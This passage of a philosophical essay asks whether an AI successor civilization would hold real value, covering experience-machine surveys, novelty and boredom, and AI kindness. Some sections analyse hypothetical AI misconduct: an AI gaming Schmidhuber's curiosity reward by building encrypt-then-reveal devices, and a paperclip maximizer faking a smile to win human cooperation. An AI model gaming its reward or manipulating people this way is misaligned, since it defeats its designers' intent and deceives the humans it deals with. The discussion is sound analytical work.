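How much they have lost depends on what the machine provides. If the first has really worked out a new proof in mathematics, her discovery is genuine, because mathematics is the same inside the machine. She has lost it only if the machine gave her the thrill without the proof. The second would have a real friend if the machines were connected and the friend were another user. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) cites virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life's users know that it is virtual, and they meet other people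 there. Its popularity suggests that people can do without physical surroundings for some purposes, but not that they would be content with simulated friends.

For successors, contact with reality mainly means understanding their own situation, achieving what they think they have achieved, and knowing other minds that actually exist. They could have all of this in a virtual world. Nozick's third reason for rejecting the experience machine, that it limits people to a man-made reality, would still count somewhat against a designed world, though less if its inhabitants knew it was designed and could study what lay outside.

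Some common reasons for refusing the machine do not apply to these successors. The philosopher Ben Bramble worries that erasing someone's memory of plugging in might replace that person with somebody else. Others say that they could not abandon their families, or that they dread the moment of going in. Successors who began their lives in machines would have no earlier life to lose and nobody to leave behind. If such worries explain all the refusals, the thought experiment gives us no evidence about whether their galaxy is good.

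### What people choose

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reports that he put Nozick's original offer to 79 first-year students, and 84 per cent preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent gave a hedonist's reason, which was that coming out of the machine every two years, as users do in the 1974 version, would be depressing. Guido Löhr later found that professional philosophers ignored the terms about as often as other people did.

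Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug into an experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In a 2010 study, he reversed the offer. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and whether they would like to unplug. About 24 students read each version of the story. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose to unplug. Half did when it meant life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 41 per cent did when they were told only that it would be nothing like the life they knew.

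These groups were small. With 24 people, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points. Basil Smith (2011) gave a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, and only 29 per cent chose reality. He does not think this shows a bias. His story emphasized having to start life again outside, and it is reasonable to want to keep the people and places one loves.

De Brigard's reversal also does not remove status quo bias. As Rowland points out, it makes the machine the status quo, so the bias favours the machine. Weijers tried to eliminate the bias with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and society,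 assume that the machine works perfectly, and say what would be best for Boris himself. About 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine.

| Study | The choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original offer | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | leave the machine for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | leave it for wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
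| De Brigard (2010) | leave it for an unfamiliar life | about 24 students | 41% |
| Weijers (2014) | for Boris, with much more pleasure in the machine | 77 students | 45% |
| Rowland (2017) | for Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 people online | 90% |

Support for reality therefore fell by about 40 points between Nozick's story and the story of Boris. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) uses the versions in between to break down the fall. Reducing irrelevant worries accounted for 16 points, and choosing for a stranger accounted for 12. Only the last 12 came from splitting Boris's life evenly between reality and the machine, the change aimed directly at status quo bias. An earlier pair of surveys, with 217 students in all, also found a difference of about 12 points.

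So 45% still refuse the machine, a little over half of the original 84%, even though life in it is "vastly more enjoyable". If everyone were a hedonist and followed the instructions, nobody would choose reality for Boris. Weijers concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. That seems right about whether those theories are true, but the result is fairly strong evidence about what people value, because nearly half of these students would give up a great deal of Boris's pleasure for reality.

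The majority who chose the machine need not be hedonists either. Rowland suggests that they may value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. To test this, he rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality. Rowland did not let them answer that the two lives were equally good, an omission that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a disastrous mistake. He replies that he asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference.

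A more serious difficulty is what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for Boris, because he loses no pleasure by it and reality might be worth something. Rowland's result shows that few people are certain that reality is worthless, but it cannot show how much people value it. Testing that requires a case where choosing reality means giving up some pleasure, as in the version with unequal pleasure.

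Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill. In their study, 29 per cent of participants accepted a machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that gave them pleasure without changing how they perceived the world. The difference suggests that some people refuse the machine because they want to stay in touch with the world, though it may also arise because pills are more familiar than tanks. The 47 per cent who refused even the pill may have wanted their feelings to suit their circumstances. A civilization whose members felt delighted at every funeral would not satisfy that preference, even if they knew all the facts.

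Relationships also matter a great deal. When Weijers asked 140 Americans online whether they would enter an experience machine, 42 per cent said yes. He asked another 101 to imagine that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them said yes. He argues in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) that people matter more to us than reality does. But the second group could not have their real friends back whatever they chose, so they may have accepted simulated friends as a consolation while still thinking it a great loss that the real ones had gone.

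### From one life to a civilization

If Boris enters the machine, the world outside is still full of people who make discoveries and have friends. For his civilization, sending him in is a small trade-off, so it reveals little about whether a good is essential. Even if everyone agreed that he should go, they might be horrified if everyone else went too.

In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) comes closest to asking about a whole civilization. She thinks Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers much more than pleasure, including opportunities to pursue truth and beauty. Her machine gives a constant high, like heroin, with no virtual world, and every sentient being is connected to one. When she asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, 5.3 per cent said yes.

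The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that including every sentient being may lead people to make a moral judgement instead of a judgement about well-being. This weakens the study as a test of prudential hedonism but makes it more useful here, because the question is whether the whole outcome is good. The encyclopedia's other objection is harder to answer. Participants may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting, although nobody connected to the machine would be bored or disgusted. They may also have disliked the sameness, which is a complaint about novelty and not about contact with reality. Inglis also did not ask them to compare this future with an empty universe, so someone could answer no and still think a galaxy of bliss was far better than nothing.

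The answers about Boris suggest that contact with reality is not an essential good, at least within a single life. If pleasure were worthless without it, moving Boris from an ordinary real life into a machine would leave him with almost nothing, yet a small majority thought the move was best for him. De Brigard's prison case cannot show this, because life in that prison might be worse than nothing. For these people, contact with reality seems to add value to a life, but pleasure can still have value without it. It is uncertain whether they would say the same about a civilization. Nearly all the participants were students or Americans answering surveys online, and opinions could shift as virtual reality becomes more familiar.

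### What hedonists say about the refusals

Some hedonists argue that even people who refuse to plug into an experience machine do so out of a concern for pleasure. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to conflict with hedonism. On this view, people want real friends because they have learned to associate friendship with pleasure, and the desire persists even when the machine would please them more. People may also refuse partly to avoid the distress they feel at the thought of plugging in.

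A pluralist, who thinks several things have final value, can accept this history and still reject the conclusion. People can begin to want something because it brings pleasure and end up wanting it for its own sake, just as they can want knowledge for its own sake even though curiosity evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Many parents would rather their children were safe than merely believe it, even if the belief would feel just as good.

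A hedonist may answer that people who reject the experience machine would change their minds after enough reflection. Philosophers have reflected on the machine for decades, and Weijers lists 28 authors who thought it refuted prudential hedonism or any view on which only mental states matter to well-being. But philosophers learn the standard verdict as students, and Löhr found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's, so their verdict is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody yet knows whether people would accept the machine after enough reflection.

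The two sides could also divide the universe. The commenter who defended alien pleasures suggests devoting part of it to whatever matter has the best experiences and using the rest in ways humans find more appealing. If successors reached 20 billion galaxies and turned 99 per cent of them into hedonium, they would still have 200 million for real friendships and discoveries. A hedonist would lose about one per cent of the possible value. A pluralist might also lose little, if real lives add less and less value as their number grows. But a pluralist who valued every further galaxy of real lives as much as the first would consider this a very bad division.

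## Novelty and curiosity

People may dislike hedonium partly because every piece of it has the same experience for as long as the matter lasts. If so, they are objecting to the absence of what Yudkowsky calls boredom, the wish to keep learning new things.

### Which repetitions are boring

According to *In Praise of Boredom*, an activity is boring if it no longer gives you new insight. A slightly recoloured level of the video game *Super Mario Brothers* teaches you nothing new, so it counts as the same level.

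On its own, this definition rules out too much. Breathing teaches nobody anything, but a civilization is no worse because its members keep breathing. Yudkowsky therefore exempts repetition that is unavoidable because it is so basic or allows so little variation, provided that more interesting activities depend on it. Examples include breathing, cell division, and the switching of transistors in an artificial mind.

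Yudkowsky also exempts things from the need for novelty if they are bound up with who someone is or what she values, and are so general that they leave an immense range of possibilities open. For example, someone working out the laws of physics might get bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence and decide to believe anything people post on the message board 4chan instead. That would be new, but it would end her discoveries. He concludes that people should look for novelty at a middle level, in what they do and think about, and not in the chemistry that keeps them alive or the principles they reason by.

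Minds that can see their own workings may find it hard to stay at the middle level. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because the opponents and strategies keep changing. Then it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine running in every game, scoring positions, sorting the possible moves and extending the best one. He admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that fully understanding intelligence would bore him in this way. He doesn't expect it to, because he knows in outline how learning works and still enjoys it, and because a mind that can edit itself could decide not to be bored at that level. Successors would probably face this choice more often than humans do, because artificial minds can inspect and change themselves more easily.

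Several readers of the essay thought the two exemptions were needlessly complicated. They pointed out that nobody gets bored with jumping in *Super Mario Brothers*, because jumping is a means of getting through the level. This might suggest that people never get bored with a mere means, which would cover both breathing and reasoning. But assembly-line work is a means to a wage, and it is notoriously boring. A rule that exempts whatever people do without noticing works better, and it explains why the chess program is content until it sees its code. However, this rule is too lenient for judging civilizations, because a civilization could satisfy it by repeating one day forever, as long as its members avoided noticing the repetition.

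### Aliens who are bored by different things

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who spend all of history on one level of a video game. He suggests they might have unconscious machines to do the tedious work of searching for a better game. If they had no fear of life becoming too simple, they might turn themselves into "orgasmium", his word for hedonium. Aliens who are satisfied when the pixels change shade would be only slightly better off by human standards.

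A civilization can also have too much novelty. Aliens with a stricter sense of novelty, who tired of things much faster than we do, would never play one game long enough to get good at it. To a human, their civilization would seem needlessly chaotic and its products lower in quality. Learning to play the violin well takes thousands of hours of fairly similar practice, and a mind that insisted on a new instrument every week would never get that much practice on any of them.

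Yudkowsky thinks that if aliens' boredom were close enough to ours, the human and alien civilizations might be "mutually worthy of tourism". A human visitor would recognize each new piece of alien art as good and as different from the last. He says evolved aliens might or might not have acquired roughly our boredom, in roughly the way we did, but he doesn't predict how common such aliens are.

### How much novelty people want

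The economist Robin Hanson doubted that this was a human value. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he asked whether the essay described Yudkowsky's concept of boredom rather than most people's. He wrote that quite a few people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn from it.

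Others replied that Hanson had overlooked differences in detail. People whose lives look identical from a distance still eat different meals, watch different films and have different conversations, and they would find real repetition unbearable. This is probably true, but it defends a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because people can watch a different film each week without learning anything. Another reader similarly noted that interest in strawberries recovers after six months without them. A person could therefore rotate through a fixed set of pleasures for a very long time, and a civilization could do the same with a library of a million experiences without ever adding to it.

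Nobody in this exchange had any data, but Hanson's examples suggest that some people, such as those who love bowling, may want very little novelty. Forcing more on them would hardly be kind. One commenter proposed giving half the available resources to players who like simple games and half to players who want ever more complex ones. The first group would use its share slowly, and the second would use it up fast.

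But wanting little novelty is different from wanting none. Someone who bowls every Thursday would presumably object to reliving the same Thursday forever. If so, novelty could be an essential good that many people need only in small amounts, as the weighted product allows.

### Whether every intelligent agent must explore

Successors may seek novelty whatever their goals are, because an agent that never tries anything new will never find a better way of doing things. Statisticians study this problem with a "two-armed bandit", named after the slot machine. Suppose one arm pays a coin with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. The agent doesn't know these probabilities or which arm is better, and it wants as many coins as possible. Every pull of the worse arm costs it a tenth of a coin on average, but if it stops trying both arms too early, it may settle on the worse one for good.

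Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out in 1985 how much checking is worth doing. Suppose the agent has pulled the worse arm n times and the arm has paid out about half the time. An arm that really paid slightly more than 0.6 could produce the same record by bad luck, with a probability of roughly e^(−nD), where

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

Over T pulls, wrongly rejecting an arm could cost an amount proportional to T, so the agent needs to get this probability down to about 1/T. Setting e^(−nD) equal to 1/T gives

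n ≈ ln(T)/0.0204.

Lai and Robbins proved that, in the long run, any agent that does well whatever the two probabilities are must pull the worse arm at least about this often, and that some such agents pull it no more often than that.

The logarithm grows very slowly. In a million pulls, the agent tries the worse arm about 680 times, or 0.07 per cent of the time. In a billion pulls, it does so about 1,020 times, or 0.0001 per cent of the time. Only about 340 of those tries come in the last 999 million pulls, and by the end they are roughly 20 million pulls apart.

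Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximizer's research to fade in the same way. He wonders whether people also tolerate more repetition as they age because they have less time left to use anything they discover. The bandit's checks are not novel in his sense, since the agent learns almost nothing from pulling a familiar lever for the 900th time.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) objected that efficient agents do show boredom while most of their options are still unexplored. Someone replied that this was like saying such agents feel hunger whenever they need to eat to live. The comparison is a good one, because an agent can refuel when it needs energy without feeling hungry, and it can explore when exploring is useful without feeling bored.

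But a slot machine with two fixed arms is an unusually simple world. Suppose instead that the probabilities may swap at random every million pulls, and someone tells the agent each time this may have happened. The agent has to start learning again each time, so it keeps pulling the worse arm about 0.07 per cent of the time. It would need to explore more if nobody told it. Exploration then never fades, though most of it is checking whether old facts are still true.

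Competition could produce more novelty. An agent with rivals can't rely on its best known method if they are looking for ways to defeat it. In some contests it only needs to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best player chooses at random and learns nothing. In an arms race, though, each side has to invent something the other hasn't prepared for, which looks much more like the mid-level novelty that humans value. This novelty would last only as long as there were serious rivals, so it would end once a paperclip maximizer had won.

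The third possibility is a world where discoveries never run out. Unlike the two-armed bandit, mathematics always has more to discover, and a new theorem occasionally turns out to be useful decades later. Some critics of the fragility argument think this makes a taste for new ideas useful to almost any agent, since it can't tell in advance which ideas will apply to new situations. They think an agent with far more computing power than humanity might solve so many hard problems that its history would contain more of value than all of human history so far, though they don't claim that the resulting civilization would be nearly as good as one with human values. Their claim depends partly on whether solving problems has any value when the solver isn't conscious. It also assumes that useful discoveries don't run out. An agent that only wants paperclips needs to know about metals, energy and spaceflight,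 and these subjects could plausibly give diminishing returns long before mathematics does.

### Why designers might build curiosity in

Successors could also value exploration for its own sake because someone built them that way. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives a practical reason to build curiosity in. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited time would discover for itself when curiosity pays off. But a real machine can carry out only a limited number of operations per second, and rewards are rare in most realistic settings. A robot rewarded only for leaving a maze, for example, may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Schmidhuber thinks curiosity is so often useful to such machines that designers should include it from the start, so that the machines don't have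 to learn it. He notes that this ignores cases in which curiosity is harmful.

Natural selection gave humans curiosity in much the same way. A machine designed like this might also keep exploring after exploration stopped being useful.

Engineers have already tried versions of this. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, combine boredom and curiosity in one algorithm and report that the agent explores effectively and gets better at predicting the effects of its actions. Peterson and Verstynen (2019) suggest that researchers have misdescribed the exploration-exploitation dilemma. They treat it as a competition between collecting known rewards and learning a model of the world, and prove that a simple greedy rule can settle it without losing any reward in the long run. If they are right, an agent that treats learning as a separate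 aim need not be less efficient, which makes such agents more likely to be built.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes predicting which tasks or data hold potential for progress as one of the bottlenecks to self-improving AI. Successors produced by self-improvement might therefore have a well-developed sense of what is interesting, but they might use it only when it is useful. A company that gives its AI curiosity to speed up training may also remove it afterwards if curiosity makes the AI less reliable at routine work.

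### A formula for curiosity

Schmidhuber's theory is that curiosity is a desire to find shorter descriptions. A learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for patterns that let it record the same history in fewer bits. When it finds one, it earns a reward equal to the saving:

reward = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h),

where h is the history so far and C is the number of bits needed to record it with a given model. Both terms use the same history. Otherwise the learner could earn a reward just by moving from a complicated room to an empty one.

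Schmidhuber's main example is Newton's law of gravity. A film of falling apples takes many bits to store if every position is a separate fact. Someone who knows the law needs to store only the starting positions, the law and whatever it fails to predict. General relativity later saved some more bits by explaining cases where Newton's predictions were slightly off. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a "discovery".

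The invented numbers below show what the formula rewards.

| What the learner observes | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A screen of random static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A film of falling apples | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| The same film, once the learner knows the law | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

The learner has nothing left to learn from the dark room, and the static has no pattern to learn, so both are boring. The apples are interesting until the learner has understood them. This account is very close to Yudkowsky's idea of boredom, under which something interesting must also be learnable and not covered by earlier insights. It also explains why the recoloured video game is boring, since the learner needs only a few extra bits to record the new colours and has no new pattern to find.

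Schmidhuber extends the idea to beauty. He says that, among comparable things, an observer finds the one with the shortest description most beautiful. A person who has seen many faces stores a typical face and records each new one by how it differs, so faces near the typical one take fewer bits to store and look more beautiful. The claim has to be limited to comparable things because a blank canvas has a shorter description than any portrait, and few people find it more beautiful. Interest depends instead on how fast the description is getting shorter. If C(D) is the number of bits an observer needs for some data D, her interest in D is proportional to −dC/dt.

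The same formula is supposed to cover science, art and jokes. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber said that a good caricaturist finds a way to represent a famous face in very few strokes. According to The New Atlantis, he claimed that one artist could draw President Obama in five lines, though he didn't show the drawing. On his account, a joke works because the punchline takes extra bits to encode at first, when the listener expected something else, and then quickly takes fewer once she sees how it fits with what came before.

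If compression alone explained art and humour, that would be good news about successors. Any mind with limited memory can gain by compressing what it knows, so the theory would apply to robots and squid as easily as to us. We might not recognize the results, though. An alien symphony could be full of patterns that its audience is just learning to hear, and a human without the same background would hear only noise.

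Schmidhuber says that his formula does not cover a song that someone finds beautiful because it recalls a first kiss, or the "beautiful" feeling of a hot bath on a cold day. These rewards come from outside the learning process. But for many people, personal associations like the memory of the kiss are a large part of what they love in music. People also listen hundreds of times to recordings they know by heart. A defender of the formula could say that they keep noticing new details, which is sometimes true, but this seems unlikely to explain why someone plays a three-chord pop song for the 300th time.

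Schmidhuber's account of consciousness explains even less. The learner appears in everything it observes, so it saves bits by having an internal symbol for itself, and he says we could call it conscious whenever that symbol is active. This describes self-representation but doesn't establish whether the learner has any experiences, so a galaxy could be full of curious compressors without anyone enjoying their discoveries.

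### The static and the box of secrets

A machine rewarded for curiosity can earn the reward in ways that no human would call curiosity. The usual example in machine learning is the noisy-television problem. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for seeing things it failed to predict, hoping it will explore a building. If a television in one room shows random static, the robot will fail to predict every frame and may stand in front of the screen indefinitely.

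Schmidhuber's own early work went through a similar change. *Driven by Compression Progress* lists a 1990 system rewarded for prediction error and a 1991 system rewarded for improvements in prediction. The second kind of reward solves the problem in principle, since a learner makes no progress on static. In practice, a learner can't be certain that a stream is random and not just difficult. It has to give up at some point, based on its experience so far, and may give up on something it could have understood.

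Yudkowsky found a way to cheat the improved version as well. By his account, Schmidhuber gave a talk at the 2009 summit proposing compression progress as the right goal to give an AI, because he thought it would lead the AI to do science and make art. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

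Suppose the regular stream is a million zeros and the key is 256 bits long. The encrypted stream looks like static, and the AI needs about a million bits to record it. Once the device reveals the key, the AI can record the stream as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits. This saves over 999,000 bits, more than the AI saved with the falling apples in the table. The device then picks another random key and starts again. An AI that wanted only to maximize this reward would have no reason to study anything else, and would fill the galaxy with such devices.

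This trick would not work on an ideal compressor with unlimited computing power. It would try every possible key as soon as it saw the stream, find the zeros, and gain nothing when the device revealed the answer. But there are 2²⁵⁶ keys, so the trick works on any learner anyone could build. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) also raises two caveats about building a general intelligence around compression progress, and credits the first to Rayhawk.

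Fixing this by no longer rewarding the AI for puzzles it has made itself would conflict with the theory's account of creativity. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes the drive as one to create new patterns as well as discover them, and a theory of art could hardly do without creation. Novelists, composers and mathematicians also set their own puzzles. Their puzzles differ from the device's because solving one of the device's teaches the AI only a random key, which will never be useful or interesting again. To a human, the next key is just another change in the shade of the pixels. A rule that captured this difference would have to distinguish deep insights from trivial ones, and the formula was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

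The example is a weaker objection to compression progress as one drive among several. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber says that many systems have problems to solve besides satisfying their curiosity, and an agent with other things to do would have a reason to leave the device alone. Most humans, for example, still go to work even though they have slot machines and crossword books.

### Whether a second identical life adds anything

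A mind could also get endless novelty by forgetting. Suppose someone discovers calculus each day and erases the memory each night, forever. Every day she learns something she didn't know, so by Yudkowsky's definition she is never bored. Most people would still find something wrong with a future like this, although nothing would seem wrong to her. If something is wrong, it must lie in the history as a whole.

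The same issue comes up when different people have the same life. Suppose the successors design the best life they can, rich in discoveries and friendships, and run a billion identical copies of it. No copy ever repeats an experience or knows about the others. One might think the extra copies add nothing because there is only one experience, occurring in many places.

Nick Bostrom argued against this in "Quantity of Experience" (2006), which claims that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than one. One of his reasons is that the universe may be so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere in it. If identical experiences counted as one, hurting somebody in such a universe would add no suffering, because the same pain would exist elsewhere regardless. This is a strong reason to count pains separately, and it would be odd to count pleasures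 differently.

The billionth experience may add less to the outcome than the first. Leibniz defended variety in this way in his *Theodicy* (1710), to explain why a wise God would not fill the world with only the best kind of creature. He says that multiplying the same thing would be superfluous, and also a kind of poverty. He points out that Midas was less rich when he had only gold, and that nobody sensible would own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil or eat nothing but partridge.

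These examples are persuasive partly because each involves only one owner. A second copy of Virgil is useless to someone who already has one but very useful to someone who doesn't. A second happy life has a new person to enjoy it, so it is worth having for her sake, however many others are just like it. Leibniz's argument therefore gives no reason to think her life goes less well. At most, it shows that a world of identical lives lacks something as a world.

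How much value a civilization of identical lives lacks depends on how one counts copies. If one life has a value of 1 and copies count in full, a billion copies are worth a billion. If value grows with the square root of the number of copies, they are worth about 31,600, and if only the first copy counts, they are worth 1. A billion different lives of the same quality are worth a billion under all three rules.

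Rules that discount copies have strange results. Hardly anyone would say that a billion identical lives of torture are only 31,600 times as bad as one, so the discount would have to apply to good lives and not to bad ones. The value of your life would also depend on whether an exact copy of you lives in a distant galaxy. In a universe large enough to contain doubles of everyone, each person's life would add almost nothing. It seems better to count every life in full and treat diversity as a further good of the whole civilization. A galaxy of identical happy people would then lack one good, perhaps an important one, but would still be worth a great deal.

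Repetition within a life is a less clear case. Suppose one mind relives its best hour for a trillion years. If repeats count in full, this future is splendid, and Yudkowsky is wrong to think it nearly worthless. If they count for nothing, it is worth only one good hour. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about this case but counts the billion copies in full has to explain why repetition in time is worse than repetition in space.

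One explanation is that the mind in the loop misses things it could have had, such as getting better at something or finding out how a problem is resolved. A copy doesn't miss out on anything just because another copy exists. On this explanation, novelty matters mainly for each person's sake. It would also explain why the woman who rediscovers calculus every day is missing something, since she never reaches the mathematics that follows from it. The explanation works less well if the mind in the loop was built for that hour and could never have wanted or done anything else. A person who still finds that future terrible probably values variety in the universe itself, apart from any benefit to those who live there.

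## Love, humour, art and play

Nearly any agent has some use for curiosity, so even successors with strange goals have a reason to keep a little of it. Friendship and humour are less obviously useful to an agent such as a paperclip maximizer. Humans have them because their ancestors faced particular pressures, and knowing those pressures gives some idea of which other minds would face them too.

### Feeling what others feel

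Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) that people predict each other by using their own brains as models. Nobody could work out in one lifetime what a person will do next by studying that person's brain from scratch, as physicists study gravity. But human brains are very similar, so people can put their own brain into a state like someone else's and see what follows. Yudkowsky calls this empathy. Part of his evidence is mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Researchers have recorded them directly in primates, and brain imaging gives consistent evidence for them in humans. Neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells explain, but the argument requires only that people somehow use their own minds to model others.

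Sympathy is a further step. A person with empathy alone can tell that you are in pain, while a person with sympathy also hurts. Yudkowsky suspects that this began in families. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C,

where B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, C is the number the helper loses, and r is how closely the two are related (½ for a parent and child). A mother who winces whenever her child is in pain will help with hunger, cold and wasps alike, without needing a separate instinct for each. The same feeling is useful among allies who return favours. If w is the chance that two allies will meet again, helping pays when wB > C. Vampire bats have a specific habit of feeding blood to hungry companions, but a person who is happy when her friends are happy has a motive to do them every kind of favour.

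Yudkowsky thinks evolution made people care about their relatives through the machinery they already had for mirroring others, because an abstract wish for relatives to get what they want would have required a definition of wanting.

An artificial mind could do without that machinery. A brain can't switch its visual areas to hearing when it gets dark and then switch them back, but a computer can reassign its resources in a moment. An artificial mind could run a separate model of a human without changing its own state. A paperclip maximizer that still needed human cooperation would treat people as complicated machines that help or resist depending on what it does to them. It might display a smile to get their help.

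Agents that valued each other only as a means could still do most of what sympathy helped human ancestors do. They could trade, keep treaties for fear of reprisal and even cooperate when cheating would benefit them in the short run. But an agent that stopped being useful would have no friends, and people who want a successor civilization to contain love would not accept this kind of cooperation as a substitute.

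Humans might accept a kind of love that worked differently from their own. An artificial mind could want a particular friend to flourish for her own sake, and understand her through a separate model without feeling what she felt. This is close to the abstract wish for another's good that evolution did not produce in humans, and Chalmers's unemotional Vulcans could have it. Humans might find it a little cold. But someone who refuses an experience machine because the friends in it are fake mostly wants friends who really care about her, and this artificial mind would really care about its friend.

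### Whether messy minds stay kind

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are much too confident that an AI would have no concern for others. He defines kindness narrowly, as caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on this. He estimates that humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources. He believes Yudkowsky and Soares are about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

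Christiano's main argument is that minds produced by evolution or training have many preferences jumbled together, and that such a small amount of kindness would handicap a mind too little for selection to remove it. The calculation supports him if the preferences are independent. If a mind has 1,000 preferences and each has a one in 200 chance of being kind, the chance that none is kind is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. But a training process that penalized kindness in one setting might suppress it in all of them. Christiano accepts a version of this worry. He argues that human evolution mostly shaped minds too simple to calculate when kindness was a waste, and that an AI that kept training on cases where it was a waste, after becoming clever enough to recognize them, would eventually stop being kind.

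Yudkowsky expects the opposite because he thinks human kindness depended on about ten accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their inability to track exactly who owed what. Christiano replies that if ten separate accidents each added some kindness, other species would probably have accidents of their own. AI systems, for instance, learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and their trainers reward them for treating people well.

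He also argues that humans can infer more about other minds from their own kindness than from their liking for art. A species without art would never have asked whether AIs will like it, so someone who reasons that they will because humans do is choosing the question to fit the answer. But any species that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would spare it, so the fact that humans turned out somewhat kind is fair evidence about other minds, though it is only a single case. Love between the successors is more like art in this respect, since humans ask about it partly because they have it.

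Soares doubts that even humans have the kindness Christiano describes. He thinks that if people met a young alien civilization, they would rather teach it about friendship than simply grant its wishes. There are also many ways to satisfy a weak creature's preferences. An AI might, for example, grant humans any wish they made, and only the most careful people would survive the results. It isn't clear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the baby should be allowed to grow up. Soares expects most of these forms of concern to lead to outcomes humans would hate.

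This dispute is about whether an AI would spare the humans it found, which would take few of its resources. If a civilization with about 10²² stars devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness, that would be the equivalent of ten billion stars, ample for any surviving humans. The rest of the civilization might still contain no love at all.

### Love between copies

Love needs at least two people, and it may be hard to count the people in a society of AIs. Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* that AI already runs as millions of instances, but that many of them working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

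Love seems to need someone whose thoughts you don't already have and who could want something different from you, so the number of instances in a civilization doesn't settle whether it contains love. If a million copies of one mind shared every memory each second, nothing would be lost when one of them stopped, and a copy that looked after the others would be doing something like what a person does when she looks after her left hand. Two copies that worked on different things for a few years without contact would be different enough to meet the requirement, even though they started out identical.

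Distance would help to separate the parts of a galaxy-wide mind. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so one end would wait up to 200,000 years for a reply from the other, and each part would have to do most of its thinking alone. But the paperclip maximizer in Alexander's pessimistic story may have separate centres for this reason, and they all still share the goal of making paperclips.

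Separate minds might also choose to become less separate. Chakrabarti's *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, which discusses what a "Good Successor" to humanity would be like, suggests that superintelligences with similar designs could predict each other very accurately. They might even open their source code to one another to avoid conflict. Friends like this would have few secrets and little to tell each other. That might end love between them, though couples who can finish each other's sentences after fifty years usually still seem to love each other.

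A mind that was completely alone would have no love in its life, but according to one theory of humour it could still be amused.

### A reward for finding mistakes

Hurley, Dennett and Adams proposed that theory in *Inside Jokes* (2011). People constantly fill gaps in their knowledge with quick guesses, and wrong guesses that go unnoticed can spoil later reasoning. Looking for these mistakes takes effort, so people evolved to enjoy finding them, a pleasure the book calls mirth. In Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012), Dennett compares jokes to chocolate cake. The taste for sugar evolved before cakes existed, and comedians exploit the taste for finding errors much as bakers exploit the taste for sugar.

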